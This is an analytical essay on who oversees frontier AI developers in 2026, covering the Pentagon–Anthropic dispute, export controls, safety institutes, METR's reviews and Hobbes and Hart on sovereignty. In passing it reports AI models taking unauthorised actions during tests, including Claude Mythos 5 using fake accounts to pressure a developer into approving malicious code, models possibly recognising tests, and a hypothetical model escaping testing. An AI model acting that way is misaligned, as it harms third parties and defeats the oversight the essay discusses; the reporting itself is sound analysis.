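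The first federal dispute of 2026 was about Claude, an Anthropic model that US defence agencies had used since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations but still forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That month Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered that its AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or he might instead treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business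 with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and section 3252 of the US Code's title on the armed forces. Section 3252 lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems if an adversary might sabotage them. He must first find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and he must notify Congress. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington.

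Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that the government's entire rationale was a four-page memo, written after both social media posts. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The government then argued that the real danger was a future poisoned update.

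The memo also said the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after writing the memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Dario Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and exceeded its authority under section 3252. But she found that Anthropic had not shown that the president exceeded his constitutional powers, and the Pentagon remained free to buy AI from another supplier.

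A panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached a different result on 25 September, upholding the exclusion under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon "had ample support for its conclusion" about the security risk. The dissenter, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

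Both rulings can stand because they concern separate designations under separate statutes. The government itself argued this in a filing described in MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, worried that Claude was unpredictable. His worry is reasonable but applies to every large model, and in California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" systems. I find Lin's account of the government's motives more convincing, though judges have often deferred to the military on what it buys.

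On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even a complete victory might not win back the Pentagon's business. MeriTalk reported that Michael said in June that the Pentagon was about two-thirds of the way through replacing Anthropic's technology.

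### A voluntary framework and a forced withdrawal

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order directed the national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. It also directed them to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security pointed out that the president could not have imposed such a requirement by order without a supporting statute, and the order cites none.

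Ten days later the Commerce Department found another way to control a release. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so by midnight it had switched both models off for everyone.

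The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the department uses to impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. The department had mostly used such notices to block sales of advanced chips to China. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal basis plausible but uncertain. The export rules count showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, and they clearly could cover a model's weights. But people who use Fable over the internet never receive the weights. The government has not traditionally treated remote use of American software as an export, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access.

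The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both the company and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyberweapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it refused. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow trick that revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, all of which the government already knew about and other public models could find.

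The partner was reportedly Amazon, which is Anthropic's investor, supplier and competitor. Amazon may have been right about the flaw and may have had good reasons to report it, but a government that relies on a company's competitors for evidence needs a way to check that evidence. Nobody outside could check it in this case because the government did not publish it. According to the R Street Institute, Anthropic said the letter gave no specific security rationale. The Harvard Law Review noted that the letter became public only when Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

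Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and the models returned the next day.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone that day. According to RANE (2026), OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

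OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just watched a competitor lose two models in an evening, and refusing would have been a large risk. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* therefore calls the arrangement "voluntary" in name only. The Center is a left-leaning think tank that often criticizes Trump, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion.

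| Episode | Law used | Who decided | Reasons published | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designation | Two procurement laws | Hegseth, after a public order from Trump | A four-page memo, which Anthropic saw only after suing | Hegseth or the courts |
| Executive order on early access | No specific statute | Trump | The order, but not the framework | Trump, Congress or, in part, the courts |
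| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export Control Reform Act | Lutnick | None officially | Lutnick, Trump or, on narrow grounds, the courts |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | None | OpenAI, at the request of unnamed officials | None | OpenAI, at some risk |

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether developers can still share their models with foreign governments.

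### Courts, Congress and voters

Officials in all four cases answer to someone. The president can dismiss a cabinet secretary, courts can strike down an order, Congress can change the law, and voters can replace the president and Congress. But most of these checks take months, while a release decision takes hours or days.

Courts were the most effective check in the Pentagon dispute. Lin suspended the measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. If Anthropic had sued over the export controls on the day the letter arrived and a judge had moved equally fast, the ruling would have come on 29 June, one day before Lutnick gave way. The case would also have been harder to win, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review. Anthropic could not have argued just that the decision was arbitrary, as it did against Hegseth. It would have had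 to show that Lutnick had violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded his powers.

OpenAI would have had even less to challenge in court, because judges review orders and the government had only made a request. A company can argue that a request was really a threat, but it would have to publicly accuse officials whose goodwill it needs for its next model.

Congress wrote the export and procurement laws and can narrow them, but the president can veto a bill that limits his powers, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. Members can still question the administration. Section 3252 required Hegseth to notify several committees of the designation, but he did not say in his letters what less intrusive measures he had considered. Several senators also wrote to the administration about the AI testing framework. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information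 on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information on it.

Secrecy does the most to weaken voters' check on their government. Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November without being able to read the rules their government was using to review new AI models. People in other countries had no vote, although the June letter was aimed at foreigners and took the models away from users worldwide.

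For 18 days, Lutnick and the president who could dismiss him were, in practice, Anthropic's final overseers. Over several years, the final overseers are probably the American electorate and the courts.

### China's regulator and the Party

China has a general procedure for stopping AI products before release. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Under an accompanying technical standard, companies are expected to test their models on hundreds of questions that a model should refuse, many of them political, and to show that it refuses at least 95%. The Cyberspace Administration of China oversees the process and can order a company to suspend its service. The rules do not apply to a model that a company develops but never offers to the public in China.

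DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose R1 model became famous in January 2025, has an owner with as much control as Musk or Zuckerberg. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, controlled the company when it released R1 and had funded its research through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. He therefore had no outside investors to satisfy and no independent board that could overrule him.

The state can still overrule Liang, formally through the regulator and informally through officials. Looking only at who appoints DeepSeek's directors would miss this influence. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports and that provincial officials were screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders. That August the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, and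 that the attempt had failed and delayed the model.

China's Cyberspace Administration, a government agency, is also the office of the Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. A company can in principle ask a court to review an agency's decision, but Chinese courts also operate under the Party's leadership. The final overseers are the Party's top leaders, whom no outside body can remove. Even they cannot recall the models DeepSeek has released, because the company publishes the weights.

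The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned before the June order that Washington could quickly come to resemble Beijing if the White House vetted models in advance. An important difference is that Anthropic could sue the Pentagon, win in one court and keep criticising the government while it appealed in another, whereas Liang has no comparable option. But with the June letter, as in the Chinese system, officials acted without giving public reasons and the company had no realistic chance to object first.

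### The suit to halt development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

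The suit does not rely on these companies' missions, so it avoids the rules that keep most outsiders from enforcing them. Under California's unfair competition law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging. The state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its own mission. If the plaintiff wins, a judge can order the defendant to stop the practice but not to pay damages.

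The nonprofits' harder task will be to show that building a frontier model is an unfair business practice. California's legislature considered the same danger in 2025 and passed SB 53, which requires disclosure rather than a halt. Judges are reluctant to use the unfair-practices law to forbid something that the legislature considered and allowed. The nonprofits can answer that SB 53 did not declare the development of these models safe or lawful. I expect them to lose on the halt, but the case could still force the companies to hand over internal documents about risk.

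If the nonprofits won, one trial judge would have stopped work at five companies, subject to appeal. The judge would have heard evidence from both sides and published reasons, a fuller process than Lutnick followed. But judges have no staff to test models, and an order against five American companies would not bind DeepSeek.

### Whether a government should have the last word

The best reason to give a government this power is that it can bind every developer in its territory. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally because less careful competitors would carry on. A government can remove that objection, at least for domestic competitors. It also has a better claim than a founder or a supplier to decide what risks the public must bear, because the public can vote it out. Days before he received the letter, Amodei himself argued that the government should be able to block a model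 if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the June order's main fault was leaving the review voluntary.

Thayer (2026) made a military version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a problem for commanders, but the Pentagon could have solved it by choosing another supplier, without barring Anthropic from unrelated business with every military contractor. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

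The Pentagon dispute also shows why a government that buys AI is a poor judge of it. In February officials wanted fewer limits on what Claude could do for them, and in June they wanted stronger limits on what Fable could do for others. Both demands might be right, but the government had a large interest of its own in each decision. A customer that can also ban the product can ask for things unrelated to safety, such as cheaper contracts or answers that flatter the president. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a new model before an election. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but the framework is secret, so outsiders would have trouble finding out.

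The evidence about the June letter is mixed. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' comparable models and that Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls, which looks like a continuation of February's quarrel. But Lutnick withdrew the controls within three weeks, and officials soon asked OpenAI, which was on better terms with them, to hold back a model too. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. I think officials were probably worried about a real danger and more willing to act because the company was Anthropic.

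Most of these objections concern how the administration used its power, and Congress could address many of them with a statute. The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. A model can do damage within hours, so the government would have to be able to act quickly, and the reasons and the hearing might have to come a few days after the order. Congress could also give the decision to an agency that neither buys nor uses the models.

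Such an agency would be independent only if the president could not dismiss its head for refusing a favour. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has made such dismissals easier.

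## Safety institutes and independent evaluators

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain are government bodies that test AI models. Neither can stop a release, and neither can METR, the nonprofit whose staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. A company that dislikes their findings can therefore release its model anyway. It can also cooperate less next time, because all three see mostly what developers agree to show them.

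### What the government institutes can do

The British institute opened in November 2023 as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute is "not a regulator", according to its founding document, and leaves release decisions to developers. Its staff test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether users can get around its safeguards, and whether it might escape human control. They send their findings to the developer, advise ministers and publish some of the results.

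Several developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let governments test models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. The American institute, which the Commerce Department set up, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. These gave it access to major new models before and after release, but no right to delay their release. The voluntary framework that Trump ordered in June 2026 also gives the government early access without a formal veto.

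Testers have the most influence when they find something the developer wants to fix. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. This was an easy case because the flaws were quick to fix and put OpenAI's own customers at risk. A company would find it much harder to accept a six-month delay because of a tester's finding.

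An institute can also embarrass a developer by publishing what it finds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that in August 2026 the British institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. The model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. The test exposed a member of the public to the kind of harm the institute exists to prevent, which is a good reason to ask who oversees such institutes.

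Anthropic and the institute also disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. If they recognised the test, the results make them look safer than they are. The institute can publish its view, but Anthropic decides which explanation to act on.

### Who controls the institutes

| Question | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | METR |
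|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and can remove its head? | The science and technology department | The Commerce Department | Its own board |
| Who sets its budget? | The department and the Treasury, with Parliament's approval | Congress and the Commerce Department | Donors |
| Who learns its findings? | The developer, ministers and sometimes the public | The developer, other agencies and sometimes the public | The developer, then the public, subject to redactions |
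| Who can overrule its advice on a release? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who can change its remit? | Ministers | The commerce secretary | Its own board |

In 2025 the British and US governments both changed the remits of their AI safety institutes, and neither needed a new law to do so. In February the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that regulation had been used "under the guise of national security", and also told CAISI to guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules.

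The changes did less damage than the names suggest. The British institute kept testing for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and CAISI kept working with OpenAI and Anthropic. But in each country a single minister was able to redefine the institute with an announcement, and a minister who found its results inconvenient could do so again. CAISI's position is particularly awkward because the secretary who controls it also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. If CAISI's staff had thought those models safe enough, they would have had to tell the secretary that they disagreed.

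This would be harder if a statute set the institute's remit, gave its head a fixed term and required it to publish its findings. In 2024 the British government promised legislation on the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR studies what AI agents can do without human help and whether they might evade their developers' control. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. All except Amazon took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from agents that the companies use internally.

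Anthropic publishes Risk Reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR reviews parts of them. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR agreed, but mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It found Anthropic's argument inadequate. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

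The next review, in October, was about whether misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend, could lead to catastrophe. Anthropic had argued in its *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, widespread misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of that report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave little credit to the company's safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring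 was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

In November METR published a much deeper study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

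METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. The main public evidence was an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

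The public could not check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company described this as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers need that analysis most to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

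Anthropic's reason for the redactions is fair, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help other companies do it. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company, which would give lawmakers the full evidence.

METR also compared what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. Anthropic's policy has an early-warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic said in the public version of its August report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too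 low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The phrase "Not yet by a factor of 2" was literally consistent with the central estimate but hid how close the call was.

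Five days later Anthropic amended its prospectus to say it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so it did not quite concede METR's point about July. METR's review may have prompted the change, and the coming share sale may also have mattered, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can be liable for their losses.

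### Permanent access for outsiders

In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both promised outside evaluators permanent access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's team had started. It also named SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

The METR team has six members, with company laptops, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside the largest banks. The terms, which the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported, are better than those for the earlier reviews:

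| | October review | November assessment | Embedded team |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR can see | The internal Risk Report | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see |
| Anthropic's rights over publication | Veto or redact anything | Redact anything not already public | No veto; redact only within narrow categories agreed in advance |
| What METR can say about redactions | Anthropic made none | Whether its findings depended on them | Whether it thinks they were justified |

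The categories include customers' data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. How narrow they are in practice will depend on how Anthropic interprets the last category. The improvement will have been small if METR repeats its November study under the new terms and most of the best evidence is still missing.

OpenAI's promise is harder to judge. METR has published a brief investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face breach and has separately tested the company's internal monitoring, but neither project shows that the permanent team Altman promised is in place.

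Preparing for an outside review can reveal problems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

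### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can act as a check on Anthropic, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is too close to the company, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant as close to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

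METR's published work is fairly good evidence against the charge that it is too close to developers. In 2026 it said three times that Anthropic's evidence or wording was weaker than the company had suggested. The objection that METR has too few staff is stronger, since two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a year's work for one person. METR also admitted after an earlier review that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them.

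The most serious problem is that Anthropic can end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Ending it would bring bad publicity, but Anthropic might accept that in a real crisis. METR's staff know this when they decide how hard to press.

Better access would not be enough. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, noting that companies do not make standardised claims about risk and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Auditors can check a company's accounts because accountants broadly agree on what counts as revenue,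 whereas an evaluator who declares a model safe is still mostly offering a judgment. The public needs to see the evidence to know how much to trust that judgment.

### A body run by the industry

Developers could also oversee one another. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety research and information about threats, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members fund it, and it has no power over their releases. Developers have since gone a little further by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

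The nuclear power industry has a stronger version. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident, because another accident at any plant could have ruined them all. Its inspectors grade each plant, and the grades affect insurance premiums. In 1988 its criticism helped push out the leaders of the utility that ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. But the government had already shut that plant down, and the institute has always worked alongside a regulator that can close reactors.

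AI developers have a similar interest in preventing one another's disasters, but they compete much more directly than regional utilities did. An agreement among them to delay models could also be an illegal restraint on competition. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that even sharing safety information risks breaking antitrust law, and proposes putting an independent body between the companies.

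### Private overseers with a government licence

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, wants competing private bodies to oversee AI developers under government licence. He thinks a single regulator would be too slow, and that if nobody acts, judges and juries with no expertise in AI will write the first standards in lawsuits. His scheme works in five steps:

- A legislature creates a commission that licenses private overseers with technical skill and independence from the industry.
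- Each overseer publishes safety and security standards.
- Developers may choose an overseer, which certifies them and audits them once a year.
- Certified developers cannot be sued for injuries or losses that other people cause by misusing their models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
- An overseer can withdraw a developer's protection, and the commission can withdraw an overseer's licence.

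None of this lets anyone stop a release. A developer that loses its certificate, or never sought one, can still launch a model, but must defend itself without that protection if sued. The protection also does not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models. Ball gives the example of an OpenAI model that escapes from testing and starts defrauding people, which he wrote more than a year before the Hugging Face breach.

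To deter developers from picking the most lenient overseer, Ball proposes collective punishment. If the commission revokes an overseer's licence, every developer that overseer certified loses protection, including those that did nothing wrong.

Whether this works depends on how likely revocation is and how long its effects last. Suppose a lenient overseer saves a developer $40 million a year, and legal protection is worth $2 billion a year. If revocation leaves the developer unprotected for a year, choosing the lenient overseer loses money on average once it raises the chance of revocation by more than 2 percentage points (40/2,000). If the developer can find a new overseer in three months, it loses only $500 million, and the threshold rises to 8 points. A strict waiting period before recertification would therefore strongly discourage developers from shopping for lenient overseers.

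But the penalty may be too harsh to use. If one overseer certified most of the large developers, revoking its licence would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once, and the commission would have strong reasons to find a milder response.

The other danger is that developers capture their overseers. Overseers would need staff who understand frontier models, and many people who do have worked for the developers or own their shares. Ball suggests making staff sell such shares, keeping recent industry employees off overseers' boards and capping the proportion of staff they make up. The pool of experts is small. Paul Christiano, for example, has been an Anthropic trustee, headed AI safety at the US institute that became CAISI and founded the research centre from which METR split in 2023. He is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Rules strict enough to remove every such connection would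 exclude some of the best candidates.

Under Ball's proposal, a federal commission would license the overseers. Its members would include the heads of agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, along with people appointed by the president and Congress. The commission could consider only an applicant's technical ability and would have no broad power to make rules. That would limit political interference, but a president who can choose or dismiss several members could still influence which overseers keep their licences.

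### How auditors gained legal force

A similar argument arose over financial audit in 1933, when the US Senate considered whether listed companies needed outside auditors and whether the government should audit them itself. Arthur Carter, who led New York's society of accountants, spoke for the private profession. Senator Alben Barkley asked him who audited the auditors, and Carter replied, "Our conscience."

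In the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, Congress required companies that sell shares to the public to file accounts examined by independent private auditors. Auditors cannot halt a company's business, but without their report the company cannot properly file its accounts and may eventually lose its stock market listing. A company must disclose when its auditor quits or is dismissed. Since 1995, an auditor who finds a serious illegal act that the company will not correct must report it to the board. The board then has one business day to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission, and if it doesn't, the auditor must.

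METR has no comparable duty or right. If it found that Anthropic was hiding a dangerous capability, it could publish a warning, subject to redactions, but the law would not require Anthropic to respond or a regulator to read it. Illinois's audit requirement will start to change this in 2028.

Giving audits legal force did not make auditors independent, because companies still chose and paid them. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding its debts. Andersen's staff had shredded documents, and the firm soon collapsed too. That left four large firms to audit nearly all big American companies, and regulators have been wary of destroying another. Ball's commission might be similarly wary of destroying a popular overseer.

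Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Auditors now report to a committee of independent directors instead of to management, and they cannot sell most consulting services to companies they audit. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work and can fine or ban them. The SEC oversees the board in turn. It appoints the board's members, approves its budget, and since a Supreme Court ruling in 2010 can dismiss the members at will. In July 2025 the board's chair, Erica Williams, stepped down at the request of the SEC's new chairman, whom President Trump had appointed.

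## Whether there must be a final authority

The board that oversees American auditors answers to the SEC, and the president picks the SEC's chairman. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that any such chain of oversight must end in a power that nobody can limit. If he was right, people who design an AI company can only choose who gets that power.

### Hobbes's argument

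Hobbes wrote after a civil war in which king and Parliament had each claimed the last word. His argument is spread over several chapters and has four steps:

1. If a power has limits, some person or assembly sets them.
2. Whoever can limit a power is superior to it.
3. A series of superiors cannot go on for ever.
4. So some power has no limits.

Hobbes argues in chapter 26 of *Leviathan*, "Of Civil Laws," that a ruler cannot escape the first step by promising to obey his own laws. Someone who can repeal a law can free himself from it whenever he likes, and "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound." The history of xAI supports this argument, since Elon Musk controlled the company and needed no outsider's consent to drop its public benefit status.

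In chapter 19 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes writes that a king with limited power ranks below whoever can limit him. Sparta's kings led its armies, but he thought the real sovereigns were the ephors, the magistrates who could restrain them. He also thought that a ruler who may name his own successor is no longer elective, and that anyone with the right to dissolve a parliament also has the right to control it. By that last test, the OpenAI Foundation's board is superior to its Safety and Security Committee, because a majority of the board can apparently replace the committee's members.

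Hobbes sets out the regress in chapter 29 of *Leviathan*. If the sovereign had to obey the law, someone would need the power to judge and punish him. That judge would be a new sovereign, who would need "a third, to punish the second", and so on without end. Hobbes accepted that the laws of nature bind a sovereign, but he gave no human the right to enforce them.

Even if every step is true, the conclusion is weaker than Hobbes wanted, because the top of each chain could be different. For example, the Communist Party's leaders have the last word on DeepSeek and American institutions have it on Anthropic, and neither can overrule the other. To show that a country must have a single sovereign, Hobbes also had to claim that nobody can divide final power. He also assumed that superiority never runs in a circle.

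In 2023, OpenAI's board was close to being a sovereign in Hobbes's sense, at least inside the company. It chose its own members, could dismiss any officer, and could rewrite its own rules, yet it gave way within four days. Hobbes wrote that subjects' duty to obey can lapse when a sovereign no longer protects them, because "he that wants protection may seek it anywhere". OpenAI's staff had found protection at Microsoft. Hobbes also thought that an assembly, unlike a monarch, loses its right to rule once someone has suppressed its power. He could therefore explain the board's fall, which showed that its power had a practical limit even though no higher authority had set one.

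### Limits that no superior sets

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart denied that every limit needs someone to impose it. In *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagines a king called Rex. Rex's subjects, officials and courts accept a rule that his word is law, except that he cannot provide for imprisonment without trial. If he tries to, the courts treat his order as void. Rex has failed to make a law, but he has not disobeyed anyone or broken a duty. Hart calls this kind of limit a legal disability.

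Anthropic's founders are in a similar position. They can win any general shareholder vote, but a vote by them to remove the Long-Term Benefit Trust's four directors would have no effect, because their shares do not carry that right. This limit holds without anyone having to order them not to do it.

Hart also separates two ideas that Hobbes treated as one. A lawmaker is supreme if it can repeal everyone else's laws, and unlimited if it can make any law it likes. Rex is supreme but not unlimited. A chain of oversight can therefore end with an overseer whose own powers are limited.

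Hobbes would have answered that somebody can change the rules, and that this person is the true sovereign. Hart points to the United States, where even the power to amend the constitution has a limit. Most amendments need the approval of three quarters of the states, but no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. A majority might try to repeal that protection first and then take away the vote, so the limit also depends on judges who would refuse to allow this.

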